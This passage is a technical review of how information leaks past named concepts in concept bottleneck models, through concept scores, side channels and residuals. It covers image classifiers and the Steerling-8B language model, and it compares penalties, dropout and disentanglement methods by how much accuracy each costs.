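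### Reducing leakage when the model is unsure

The remedy proposed by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, called MixCEM, builds on the observation that concept predictions become less certain on noisy photographs. Each concept has two fixed vectors, c̄⁺ for present and c̄⁻ for absent, which are the same for every input. The model adds to each a residual r(x) computed from the photograph and scales it by the certainty of the concept prediction:

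v⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p)) × r⁺(x),

and likewise for v⁻. H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probability in bits. At p = 0.99, the model keeps about 92% of the residual. At 0.7 it keeps 12%, and at 0.5 nothing. A correction then selects v⁺ or v⁻, as in other embedding models, but on a noisy photograph this vector should be close to the fixed one.

This works only if the fixed vectors are useful on their own, so training includes a label loss computed from the true concepts and the fixed vectors alone. This loss is stricter than Espinosa Zarlenga's later term, which leaves the residuals in place. The model also drops residuals at random during training. At test time, it averages its predictions over 50 random selections of residuals.

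With every concept corrected, MixCEM reached 90.4% on the noisy birds with 22 concepts and 83.7% on the noisy animals with nine. Both figures exceed what the true concepts alone support, so some useful information still came through the residuals. On the animals with all 85 concepts, it reached 100%. On clean photographs, it was at most about 2 points less accurate than the best concept-based model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also saw gains on blurred, shrunken and rotated images, and with models trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers.

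MixCEM makes a model easier to correct but hardly more accurate without corrections. Uncorrected, it correctly classified 11.6% of noisy bird images and, with nine concepts, 16.7% of noisy animal images. Correcting it also requires a person who can recognise the concepts in the noisy image. On CIFAR-10, where the concept labels came from CLIP, the model reached 48.8% accuracy on noisy images with a fifth of the concepts corrected, below the minimum standard of 63.9% set by using the true concepts alone.

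The scaling also works only if unfamiliar input makes the model less certain, which a misleading background may not do. The researchers tested this with bird photographs whose backgrounds matched the species during training but not at test time. With an incomplete vocabulary, MixCEM was more accurate than the other leaky models, and with all concepts corrected it beat the embedding model trained for corrections by more than 10 points. But with the complete vocabulary and no corrections, the plain bottleneck did better than MixCEM. Shortcuts may be a problem for all neural networks, but a path around the concepts gives the background another way to affect the answer.

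## Ways to limit leakage and side-channel use, and their price

A developer can try to keep unnamed information out of the concept scores, keep concept information out of the side channel, or train the model to depend less on the channel. These methods should lower accuracy where the named concepts are insufficient for the task, because the model can no longer make up for the missing ones, but should lower it little where the concepts suffice. For example, a four-species model with only the concept "dark wings" must fall from 100% accuracy to 50% once neither the concept scores nor the side channel carries the beak shape. If the vocabulary also includes "hooked beak", closing both routes need not lower accuracy. Most experiments fit this expectation, provided that "suffice" also covers how well the model predicts its concepts and combines them.

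### Separating the channel from the concepts

If a side channel repeats the information in the concepts, the label predictor can ignore the concepts. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola et al., 2023) compares three ways to make the side channel, or residual, carry different information from the concepts. In all three, the label predictor learns from true concepts, and the label loss updates the residual units but not the concept predictor.

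Two of the methods remove correlation. One adds a loss equal to the sum of the squared covariances between concepts and residual units. The other, iterative normalisation, transforms the concept and residual values x in each training batch:

x′ = D Λ^(−1/2) Dᵀ (x − μ),

where μ is the batch average, and D and Λ contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The full transformation removes all correlation, but it can destabilise training, so the method approximates it in a few steps.

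Removing the correlation between a residual and the concepts can still leave a complete copy of the concepts' label information in the residual. Suppose dark wings and a hooked beak are independent, each is present in half of the birds, and a residual unit is on when exactly one of them is present. The unit has zero correlation with each concept, yet the two concepts together determine it exactly.

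The third method penalises mutual information, which covers such cases. A small network, q, learns to predict the residual r from the concepts c, and the penalty is

E[log q(r|c)] for matching pairs − E[log q(r|c)] for random pairs.

If the concepts help to predict the residual, matching pairs score higher than random ones and the penalty is positive.

The researchers replaced each model's concepts with those of another image to test whether it used them, and supplied a random residual to test whether it used its channel. On CIFAR-100, the concepts were 20 broad categories with five classes each. On their own they support 20% accuracy, so the channel has to add log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, to identify the class. The bird and knee datasets used their usual concept vocabularies, which are nearly complete.

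| Data | Channel | Normal accuracy | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | None | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mutual-information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |
| Birds | None | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Birds | Ordinary | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Birds | Mutual-information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |
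| Knees | None | 69% | 96% | 39% | – |
| Knees | Ordinary | 72% | 78% | 67% | 46% |
| Knees | Mutual-information penalty | 67% | 94% | 40% | 66% |

With an ordinary side channel, the CIFAR-100 model makes almost no use of its concepts, since giving it wrong ones barely affects it. The mutual-information penalty makes the model use its concepts more, but with both correlation methods, accuracy stayed at 59% when the model was given another image's concepts. On birds, the correlation methods lowered this accuracy only to about 60%.

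A side channel can still determine the label after it has been separated from the concepts. The penalised CIFAR-100 model's accuracy falls from 60% to 11% when it receives a random residual. The penalty acts only on information that the channel shares with the concepts, so the channel can still carry information that the concept vocabulary lacks. For example, a beak detector is independent of wing colour, but it still determines whether a dark-winged bird belongs to species 1 or 2.

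Debot and Marra make this objection and add that separation is not necessary either, because a model that does not use its channel depends only on its concepts, whatever the channel contains. Separation can even harm the model that picks rules from a rulebook. A complete vocabulary already holds everything relevant to the task, so a channel with no information about the concepts would have to pick rules at random.

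The accuracy losses in the table seem to be the reverse of what one would expect. The penalty doesn't reduce accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has the least complete vocabulary, but lowers it by 3 points on birds and 5 on knees. The likely reason is that the ordinary channel was correcting mistakes in the predicted concepts. That requires information about the true concepts, which the penalty removes. The penalised bird and knee models are within 2 points of the models without a channel.

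### Dropping the channel at random

Kalampalikis and colleagues switch off the whole channel with probability p during training, which makes the average label loss

(1 − p) × loss with the channel + p × loss without it.

A label predictor that ignores the concepts does badly on the second term. But the two terms need not conflict. In the four-species model, suppose the channel is 1 for a hooked beak, −1 for a straight one and 0 when switched off. The label predictor can identify every bird when the channel is 1 or −1, and give two species equal probability when it is 0. Both terms are then as low as the concepts and the channel allow, for any p below 1. Dropout therefore penalizes a model for using the channel in place of the concepts, but not for using it to add information they lack.

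This would explain a result that surprised Kalampalikis and colleagues. Their models with incomplete vocabularies stayed as accurate as an unrestricted network even when p was close to 1, while those with complete vocabularies lost a little accuracy as p rose. They recommend a p of about 0.8 and suspect that heavy dropout slows the channel's learning, so models that use it may need longer training. Debot and Marra found the same limit on face tasks, where dropout made predictions less dependent on the channel only to the extent that accuracy didn't fall.

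Removing the channel altogether, a harsher test, lowered accuracy on smile detection from 80.9% to 80.7%. A small drop is to be expected there, because the seven true concepts support 84.5% accuracy, more than the unrestricted network's 78.5%. On birds, removing the channel lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

Removing the side channel does not stop leakage through the concept scores, as the joint bottleneck in the clothing test showed. Kalampalikis and colleagues limit leakage by letting each class use only relevant concepts, so the scores for T-shirts, pullovers and shirts depend only on "tops". Their model reached 90.3% accuracy without this restriction, although its eight concepts support at most 60%. The restriction lowered accuracy to 57.3%, bringing back almost all of the loss that leakage had hidden. When related concepts had to share a fixed total probability but the classes were not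 restricted, accuracy was 67.6%, with large differences between runs.

The restriction does not guarantee that the model is free of leakage, although Kalampalikis and colleagues regard it as such. A linear layer can separate any number of classes using one real-valued score, so three slightly different values for "tops" would be enough to separate three classes. Their leakage measure counts only accuracy above the 60% ceiling, so it would miss leakage that makes up for wrong concept predictions while accuracy stays below that ceiling.

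### Penalising disagreement

Debot and Marra act on the use of the channel instead of its contents. They subtract

β × D(prediction with the channel, prediction without it)

from the quantity that training maximises. D measures how far apart the two sets of label probabilities are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model learns the fixed value that replaces the channel during training.

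The penalty can lower the model's confidence without changing its answers. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of the two probabilities. Without the beak detector, a dark-winged bird is equally likely to be species 1 or species 2. With the detector, the best compromise between accuracy and agreement gives the right species a probability of 78% at β = 1 and 58% at β = 5. The right species is still the more likely one, so accuracy remains 100%, and the answer still depends on the detector. When one species is more common or the detector is unreliable, a strong penalty can change the answer as well.

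Debot and Marra trained models on CelebA to predict whether a face was recorded as male, young or attractive from the other attributes, which do not fully determine any of these labels. The penalty made the models less dependent on their side channels, but greater independence eventually lowered accuracy, so a developer can choose how much accuracy to give up for independence. At similar accuracy, the penalty made models more independent than dropout did. Fitting the concepts' contribution separately from the residual's, as Shang and colleagues did, helped only slightly.

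For the linear model that judges whether a face looks young, moving weight to named concepts lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%. Debot and Marra compared the most accurate model trained with a penalty to the most accurate one trained without it, and choosing the penalised model by its accuracy favours weak penalties. The 0.19-point drop therefore comes from using the side channel less, and closing it completely could lower accuracy further.

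Digit addition, where the concepts determine the answer, only partly fits the expectation. Use of the side channel could be removed with little loss of accuracy when the label predictor was flexible, but not when it was linear.

### Pulling each score towards a fixed value

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a way to remove leakage from the scores themselves. It penalises I(Z;X|C), the information that a concept's score Z holds about the image X beyond the concept's true value C. In practice, the model adds random noise with a variance of 1 to each score s, and the penalty for a yes-or-no concept is

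γ × (s − t)² / 2,

where the target t is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The weight γ controls how tightly the scores cluster around their targets.

Suppose a model encodes the beak in its "dark wings" score by using 4 for species 1 and 2 for species 2. Each score is 1 away from its target of 3, which adds a penalty of γ/2. Because of the noise, a threshold at 3 still puts a bird on the wrong side 16% of the time. A wider gap would reduce these errors but increase the penalty, which ordinary joint training doesn't have.

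The paper tests this with concept vocabularies that deliberately omit some factors. The task is to name an object's shape in MPI3D and Shapes3D, two image datasets whose pictures vary in a few known factors. The paper measures leakage as the share of uncertainty about the omitted factors that the concept scores remove, beyond what the true concepts reveal.

| Dataset | Leakage, no penalty | Leakage, strong penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Weak | Medium | Strong |
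|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 46.0% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 32.2% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 90.1% | 88.7% |

The accuracy loss that leakage had hidden is clearest in the two shape tasks. Their concepts contain little information about an object's shape, so almost all of the original accuracy came from unnamed information. The strong penalty lowers accuracy to about the level of hard models that predict their concepts in sequence, which reached 24.2% and 29.7%. The paper argues that this drop is not a defect, since it shows that predictions rely less on unnamed information. That is right about what the concepts explain, but a user still gets a wrong answer for at least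 two in three pictures.

On Shapes3D, the weak penalty reduces measured leakage from 18.1% to 2.5%, with accuracy still at 100%. This measurement covers only the omitted factors, which are the colours of the floor and the walls. Information about the shape can still pass through the scores without affecting the measured leakage, and the perfect accuracy suggests that it does.

The strong penalty lowers accuracy by 4.1 points on birds and 2.4 on animals, even though both vocabularies lack many of the annotated attributes. These models leaked little before the penalty, and the remaining concepts probably still distinguish most of the classes. On CIFAR-10, the penalty barely reduces leakage, so the 3.3-point drop there doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by eliminating it. The paper acknowledges that removing all unnamed information is difficult for varied images.

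### Training against the leakage score

A developer can also put the leakage score into the training loss. The usual way to estimate mutual information sorts scores into bins, and a small change in a score then often has no effect on the estimate, so training cannot tell which way to adjust it. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* introduces f-CBM, which uses a smooth estimate instead:

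I(ĉ;y) ≈ average of log [p(ĉ|y) / p(ĉ)].

The model estimates each density p from how close the scores of other training examples are. For each concept, the leakage loss is then

[(I(ĉ;y) − I(c;y)) / H(y)]².

This loss squares the concepts-task leakage score instead of cutting it off at zero, so it also penalizes a predicted concept that holds less label information than the true one. The four-valued "dark wings" score has a loss of 0.5² = 0.25. The loss falls to zero if species 1 and 2 share one score and species 3 and 4 share another. The weight of this loss increases gradually during training so that the model can learn the concepts first.

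f-CBM also has a more expressive label predictor, a single layer of a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN). It replaces each weight with a learned curve, and the score for a class is the sum of the curves' values for all the concepts. A concept can then count strongly up to a certain level and no further. This helps only when concepts have graded values. With yes-or-no concepts, each curve has just two points and does the same work as an ordinary weight, so a KAN layer still cannot compute exclusive-or.

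The main test sorts news items into four categories using a photograph, a short summary and 195 concepts. The researchers varied the leakage loss and the label predictor independently. Adding the leakage loss reduced leakage by 73%, from 0.279 to 0.075, and lowered accuracy from 98.18% to 97.97%. The KAN layer reduced leakage by 30%, halved the error in the concept scores and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. An independently trained model reached 97.3% on the same task, so the concept vocabulary was almost sufficient, and we would expect only a small loss of accuracy.

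In a test with 15 bird species, f-CBM reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for the next best concept-based model and 91.3% for an unrestricted network. f-CBM's leakage was 0.026, only slightly below the 0.029 of the next best concept-based model, so something else must explain most of its lead over that model, perhaps its more expressive label predictor.

These leakage figures are limited by their reference values. The "true" concepts in these tests are similarity scores from models such as CLIP, which can already contain information about the label that is unrelated to the concept's name. The leakage loss does not count any of this information as leakage, so a leakage score near zero means that f-CBM adds little to what the similarity scores already leak. A low leakage score also does not rule out a separate bypass, as the energy-based model tested by Skirzyński and colleagues shows.

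### A penalty that raises accuracy

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports that limiting leakage can raise accuracy, although the expected trade-off predicts at least a small loss. Its training objective penalizes the information that the predicted concepts hold about the image, using the term β × I(X;C), and rewards information about the label. On CUB, this raised the accuracy of a soft, jointly trained model from 70.8% to 72.7% and lowered its oracle impurity score from 4.69 to 2.01. On aPY, another set of photographs with annotated attributes, one version of the penalty raised accuracy from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the unrestricted network's 86.6%. On AwA2, however, one version lowered the accuracy of an independently trained hard model from 83.6% to 82.3%.

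A penalty can improve accuracy by reducing overfitting, so gains with a full vocabulary are consistent with the expected pattern. It is less clear that restricting information caused them. The paper reports that plain bottleneck models retained less information about the image than their penalised counterparts, the opposite of the penalty's intended effect. Tests of six values of β were inconclusive. In one of the two versions, β appears in the final loss only as a factor of 1 − β on the concept terms, so a higher value weakens concept training and adds no separate limit on information. The oracle impurity score is also an unreliable measure of leakage. These results are therefore weak evidence that closing a route the model needs for extra information can be done without reducing accuracy.

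### Leaving the route open

Another option is to leave the channel open and train the model to respond better to corrections. Even when a model does well with every concept corrected, correcting only some of them can make its prediction worse. Verghese and colleagues add a loss of

max(0, label loss after one more correction − label loss before it),

averaged over randomly chosen sets of concepts that a person has already corrected. They tested this on CUB models with 50 concepts and a residual. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term alone, 91.2% of the tested sequences of corrections made the label loss worse than before any correction at some point. The new loss reduced this to 51.4%. Accuracy without corrections was 78.11%, compared with 77.94% for a model trained with neither term. The price is close to zero because the model keeps its unnamed information, so any hidden loss stays hidden.

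## A language model split into named concepts, discovered concepts and a residual

Predicting a missing word can depend on a text's topic, grammar, spelling and tone, so a list of concepts written in advance is unlikely to be complete. Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, therefore combines a large vocabulary of named concepts with two unnamed paths. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They are from Guide Labs, which develops the model and has a commercial interest in it, and most of the measurements below are the company's own.

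The named vocabulary has 33,732 concepts. To build it, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouped and filtered about 500 million tags. The concepts range from broad themes to narrow topics, and some describe style, such as a formal tone. A second model then labelled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text with these concepts.

### One hidden state in three parts

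Steerling-8B writes by filling in masked tokens, in blocks of 64. At each position, its main network produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model would compare h with a list of weights W_y for every possible token y, which gives each token a score. Steerling-8B first writes the state as a sum:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

The named part, k̂, adds up one learned vector per named concept, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The discovered part, û, does the same for 101,196 concepts that have no labels and that the model learns for itself. The residual is whatever remains, ε = h − k̂ − û. Since the output layer is linear, each token's score splits exactly into three terms:

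score of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y.

Substituting the definition of ε into the first equation gives h̄ = h, so with the residual included, the output layer receives the same state as it would without the split. The design therefore divides information among three parts but does not limit how much reaches the output layer.

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, (3, 2), and the weights for some token are (1, 1), so its score is 5. If the named part is (2, 0) and the discovered part is (0.5, 1.5), the residual is (0.5, 0.5), and the three parts contribute 2, 2 and 1. If the named concepts are useless and their part is (0, 0), the residual becomes (2.5, 0.5), the contributions become 0, 2 and 3, and the score is still 5.

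By the same arithmetic, changing a named activation has no effect if the model recalculates the residual, because the new residual cancels the change. The edit works only if the residual keeps its old value, and the token's score then shifts by an amount that can be calculated in advance.

### How training separates the parts

Guide Labs trains the whole model with four losses of equal weight. The language loss measures errors in predicting masked tokens from h̄. The concept loss compares the named activations with the labels, which say only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. The model therefore combines the activations k_t of its masked tokens into one probability:

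P(concept in passage) = 1 − Π(1 − k_t).

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64, so one strong activation anywhere in the passage is enough.

A reconstruction loss trains the discovered part, û, to match h − k̂_true, where k̂_true is the named part calculated from the labels. The discovered concepts thus learn to represent everything that the named ones leave out. Madsen and colleagues write that the residual is zero when this succeeds, but a zero residual also requires correct predictions of the named concepts. If û matches its target exactly, the residual is k̂_true − k̂, which corrects the errors in the named activations.

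The last loss penalises covariance between the named and discovered parts and updates only the discovered part. The two parts can still share information even after covariance is removed, as in the classifiers that Zabounidis and colleagues studied.

These losses don't directly stop the model from relying on the residual, so Guide Labs also drops the residual at random during training. The dropout rate was 10% in the main training run and 30% in a shorter second stage called mid-training. When the residual is present, any change to a concept's vector changes the residual by the opposite amount, so the prediction stays the same. When the residual is dropped, it no longer cancels the change, so a poor concept vector can raise the language loss.

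To curb leakage, Guide Labs sometimes calculates the named part of the output layer's input from true labels instead of predictions. This gives the language loss less opportunity to push extra information into the predicted activations. Training uses true labels every time at first, half the time by the middle of the main run, and never by the end of mid-training, because no labels are available when people use the model. The protection therefore stops before training does, although the concept loss continues.

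Madsen and colleagues tested this in smaller models by reducing the use of true labels to zero early on. Capability stayed the same, but the named concepts matched their names less well. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the tokens each concept promotes most fit the concept's name. The average rating was about 2.6, compared with 3.7 when true labels stayed in use half the time.

That score concerns the direction of a concept's vector, and a vector can point to the right words while its activation carries other information. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" activation that also encodes gender. This activation's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly, but the label "sports" only partly describes what the activation responds to. Unlike Parisini and colleagues, they do not measure leakage by comparing predicted concepts with true ones.

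Their final concept loss of 0.002 is also hard to interpret, because a low loss is easy to reach when nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any one passage. If ten were present, giving every concept the same probability of 10 in 33,732 would already bring the loss down to about 0.0027. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports a better measure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts in new text.

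### What the concept share counts

According to the announcement, over 84% of the token-level contribution comes from the concept module, meaning the named and discovered concepts together. Madsen and colleagues define this share as

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|),

averaged over predictions. In the example with contributions of 2, 2 and 1, it is 80%. They report the following values after each stage of training, the last of which teaches the model to follow instructions.

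| Stage | Share from concepts | Overlap of named and discovered parts | Match between concepts and names (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training | 85.1% | 1.907 | 3.73 |
| Mid-training | 87.6% | 1.546 | 3.77 |
| Instruction training | 89.3% | 2.863 | 3.81 |

Guide Labs does not report the share due to named concepts alone. Its 89.3% figure combines the named part with the discovered part, which is itself a side channel, so the named share could be almost anything. In the example, the combined share would still be 80% if the named part contributed 0 and the discovered part 4. Guide Labs' code repository includes a notebook that splits each token's score into the three contributions, so users can calculate the named share.

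The formula can also overstate the concepts' influence because it ignores signs. If the named part adds 10 to a score, the discovered part subtracts 10 and the residual adds 1, the concept share is 95%, although the residual supplies the entire net score. The formula also counts contributions that raise every token's score equally, even though these don't change the probabilities.

The concept share also depends on how the model stores its discovered concepts. Storing a separate vector of 4,096 numbers for each concept would take about 414 million numbers. Guide Labs instead builds all the vectors from 256 shared ones, which reduces the total about fifteenfold. In tests on smaller models, this lowered the concept share from about 90% to 80% without reducing capability.

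Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, who are outside the company, tested the named concepts in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026). They left out the discovered concepts and measured the fraction of the state's response to small changes that falls outside the directions in which the active named concepts respond. A value of 0 means the named concepts account for all of the response, and 1 means they account for none. The value fell below 0.1 with about 500 concepts, or 1.5% of the named vocabulary, whereas it was above 0.8 for the written reasoning of another language model, Qwen2.5.

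Barbiero and colleagues conclude that named concepts account for much of what drives the model's predictions. But their analysis leaves out the discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much the full model relies on each group. Five hundred vectors can also cover many directions regardless of their names, as the experiments with random phrases showed. The result is better evidence that a few hundred named concepts can stand in for the rest of the named vocabulary than that their names explain the predictions.

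### Removing the residual before or after training

Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished model had a small effect on several benchmark tasks, and takes this as a sign that predictions do not depend on a hidden channel. Madsen and colleagues also trained models without a residual from the start, which forces the concept share to 100%, and these did much worse. On HellaSwag, a test that asks which of four endings best continues a passage, they scored about 31%, compared with 36% for models with a residual. Guessing gives 25%, so training without the residual lost nearly half of the improvement over guessing. Validation loss was also higher throughout training.

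These results answer different questions. Barbiero and colleagues call a residual isolated if removing it after training gives the same model as training without it:

remove(train(model)) = train(remove(model)).

Guide Labs tested the left side on Steerling-8B and the right side on smaller models. The two sides would match if the residual had no effect on what the other parts learned, but Steerling-8B's parts are all trained together. Barbiero and colleagues propose training the concept part on its own loss and letting the residual learn from the concept part's output without influencing the concept part.

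A residual could matter a lot during training and little afterwards for several reasons. Without it, the output layer receives only sums of concept vectors. In the smaller models, the hidden state has 2,304 dimensions, but the discovered part can vary in only 256 of them. The named part can reach other dimensions, but the concept loss ties its activations to the labels. Early in training, Guide Labs replaces both parts with target values that add up to the full hidden state. It does so less often as training goes on, and without a residual, errors in the predicted parts then reach the output layer uncorrected.

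With a residual, the output layer receives the full hidden state even when the predicted concepts are poor. The reconstruction loss then moves more of that state into the discovered part, and dropout trains the model to work when the residual is missing. During Steerling-8B's main training run, the concept share rose from 62% to 85%. By the end of mid-training, Steerling-8B had trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, while the smaller models had trained on at most 30 billion. The smaller models may not have trained long enough for the residual to become less important.

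The benchmarks may also understate the damage. In a multiple-choice test, the model can become less certain without making more mistakes. The effect could be larger in free writing, where errors can build up from one token to the next.

Neither experiment removes the discovered concepts, so even if removing the residual had no effect, the named concepts could still be far from sufficient.

In an earlier report by the company, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) describe a design with h̄ = k̂ + û and no separate residual. They found that models with and without concepts had nearly the same benchmark accuracy throughout training, which is hard to reconcile with the later loss on HellaSwag. The results may differ because the earlier description gives each discovered concept its own vector, without the limit of 256 dimensions, so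 the vectors together could rebuild the hidden state more fully. If so, both designs stay accurate by letting a lot of information bypass the named concepts, through the discovered concepts in the earlier design and the residual in the later one.

### What the discovered concepts reveal about the vocabulary

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how the company names discovered concepts after training. The company lists the tokens that a concept's vector promotes most and looks for a common theme. One concept promotes British spellings, another promotes words for "you" in six languages, and others cover numbers written as words, typing errors and broken text encoding.

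Most of these concepts describe the form of a text, while many of the named ones describe its subject, purpose or tone. The examples therefore suggest that the named set is missing concepts that people can easily name once they see them.

The company also scored every concept for coherence, combining three measures calculated from the model's representations. Named concepts mostly scored between 0.35 and 0.45, and discovered ones between 0.20 and 0.30. A language model given the top tokens and labels rated both groups about equally crisp, usually 7 or 8 out of 10. These ratings check whether a list of words has a clear theme, but not whether the concept becomes active in the texts its label describes.

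The discovered concepts also cannot all be independent. More than 100,000 vectors share 256 dimensions, so many must overlap heavily, and several differently named concepts can carry much of the same information. This overlap may be why increasing the number of discovered concepts from three to five per named concept brought no measurable benefit in the smaller models, since it added more vectors to the same space.

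### Do named concepts suffice at larger scales?

Madsen and colleagues tested whether the concept module hurts performance more as language models get larger. They trained models that predict the next token and models that fill in masked tokens, at many sizes, each with and without the module.

Guide Labs describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, the number of arithmetic operations used for training. The planned budgets ran from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations for models with concepts, a factor of 31, and from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ for models without them, a factor of 17. The range exceeds three orders of magnitude only if it includes Steerling-8B itself, which took 7.6 × 10²² operations. Guide Labs did not train an equivalent 8-billion-parameter model without concepts, so nobody has directly measured the module's effect at that size.

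The reported "fixed offset" is a shift in the exponents of the scaling curves. If C is compute, the lowest loss falls roughly as C^(−0.060) for next-token models without concepts and as C^(−0.070) for those with them. For models that fill in masked tokens, the exponents are −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them. Taken literally, these exponents mean that the models with concepts improve faster as compute grows and would eventually overtake the others.

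Madsen and colleagues give a less surprising explanation for the steeper curves. Every model uses the same vocabulary, which handicaps the smallest ones most. The concept module makes up about 89% of the parameters when the main network has 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The curves are steeper partly because this handicap shrinks as models grow. A fit that allows for a lowest possible loss predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, slightly better than the actual 2.72.

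Comparisons with other companies' models give only a rough idea of how much accuracy Steerling-8B loses by using concepts, because the models also differ in their training data. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks before instruction training. Six models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. Steerling-8B beat two of them, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B.

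The model's structure should also keep the performance penalty small, because the residual restores the original hidden state and so lets the model use information that no concept captures. The scaling curves measure how much the additional parameters, loss terms and dropout reduce performance, not how well a model could predict from its named concepts alone.

The concept share grew with compute, but two fitted curves give different limits for it. A curve based on compute alone approaches 100% and predicts 91.5% for Steerling-8B. Another, which treats parameter count and training tokens as separate variables, levels off at about 86% and predicts 84.4%. The actual share after mid-training was 87.6%. The second curve fits the smaller models better, so the data do not establish that the residual would disappear with enough scale.

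Even if it did disappear, the discovered concepts might have replaced it. The experiments use a fixed vocabulary of 33,732 named concepts and do not test it alone. A larger model can make more distinctions, so a fixed vocabulary might even cover a smaller share of the distinctions it can make. A direct test would set the discovered part and the residual to fixed values in models of several sizes and compare the remaining accuracy. Training with vocabularies of different sizes would also help, as removing concepts did for the image classifiers.

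Barbiero and colleagues claim more broadly that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. They report that language models built on their principles match ordinary ones. These models also use a residual to supply missing information. They accept that a prediction based only on incomplete concepts has less information. With the residual, the whole model can match an ordinary one, but its interpretable part cannot, so there is still a trade-off between the two.

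### Do the concepts have any effect?

In *Steerling-8B*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, the user simulus likens the model's design to placing a sparse autoencoder before the output layer. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal states into a small number of active features. The user warns that training these features to match labels could make a model look interpretable even though the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The user also asks interpretability researchers for their views, so the criticism is more a doubt than a finding.

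Each named concept's activation is a term in the token's score, so changing it while the other parts stay fixed changes that score. The objection is therefore too strong if it means that the concepts have no effect. But the effect may be small, and the discovered part or the residual may contain the same information, in which case removing a concept from the named part would leave much of its influence in place.

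Madsen and colleagues tested the named concepts by steering the model towards 72 of them, chosen at random. A language model scored the resulting texts from 0 to 2 for quality and for how strongly they expressed the concept. After the main training run, the concept score was 1.07 with steering, 0.03 without it, and 0.91 when the researchers described the concept in the prompt. Steering produced lower-quality text than prompting, scoring 0.97 against 1.59. For about a third of the concepts, the activation stayed near zero at every steering strength.

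The researchers then trained the model to respond to steering. For short periods during mid-training, they added a concept's vector to the hidden state and rewarded the model for activating the concept and for giving more probability to words typical of it. After mid-training, the concept score was 1.25 and quality was 1.06.

This shows that many of the named vectors can influence what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on them, because steering adds the vector at several layers before the concept module, so the change can reach the output through any of the three parts. Researchers also steer ordinary language models, which have no concept module, by adding vectors. To suppress a concept, Guide Labs pushes the hidden state away from it and lowers the scores of tokens its vector favours, which goes further than setting one activation to zero.

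### Cleaning the unnamed path

Another kind of language model is designed to remove concept information from its side channel. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adds a layer of named concepts to Llama 3 8B, an existing language model, and places an unnamed layer, the side channel, beside it. Both feed into the output layer. The researchers consider the unnamed layer necessary because the named concepts cannot cover everything that writing requires.

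A small linear classifier learns to predict the concept from the unnamed layer, while that layer learns to make the classifier's predictions uniform. If the predictions become uniform, the classifier can no longer detect the concept in the layer, but a nonlinear classifier still might.

The vocabularies are tiny compared with Steerling-8B's, consisting of the classes of four datasets, such as positive and negative reviews or four kinds of news. The researchers steered the model by setting one concept to a high value and the others to zero, then checked whether the text it wrote belonged to the chosen class. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

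| Dataset | Classes | Steering success, cleaned | Steering success, not cleaned | Perplexity, cleaned | Perplexity, not cleaned | Perplexity, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 59.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 12.4 | 6.6 |
| AGnews | 4 | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 35.1 | 41.5 |

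Cleaning the unnamed layer makes the models much easier to steer. Without cleaning, steering succeeded about as often as chance on the film reviews. It did better than chance on AGnews and DBpedia, where random choices would succeed about 25% and 7% of the time, so the concepts had some influence there. Sun and colleagues nevertheless describe success without cleaning as close to chance. Cleaning almost doubled perplexity on the film reviews but raised it only slightly on the other three datasets. They do not regard small differences in perplexity as important.

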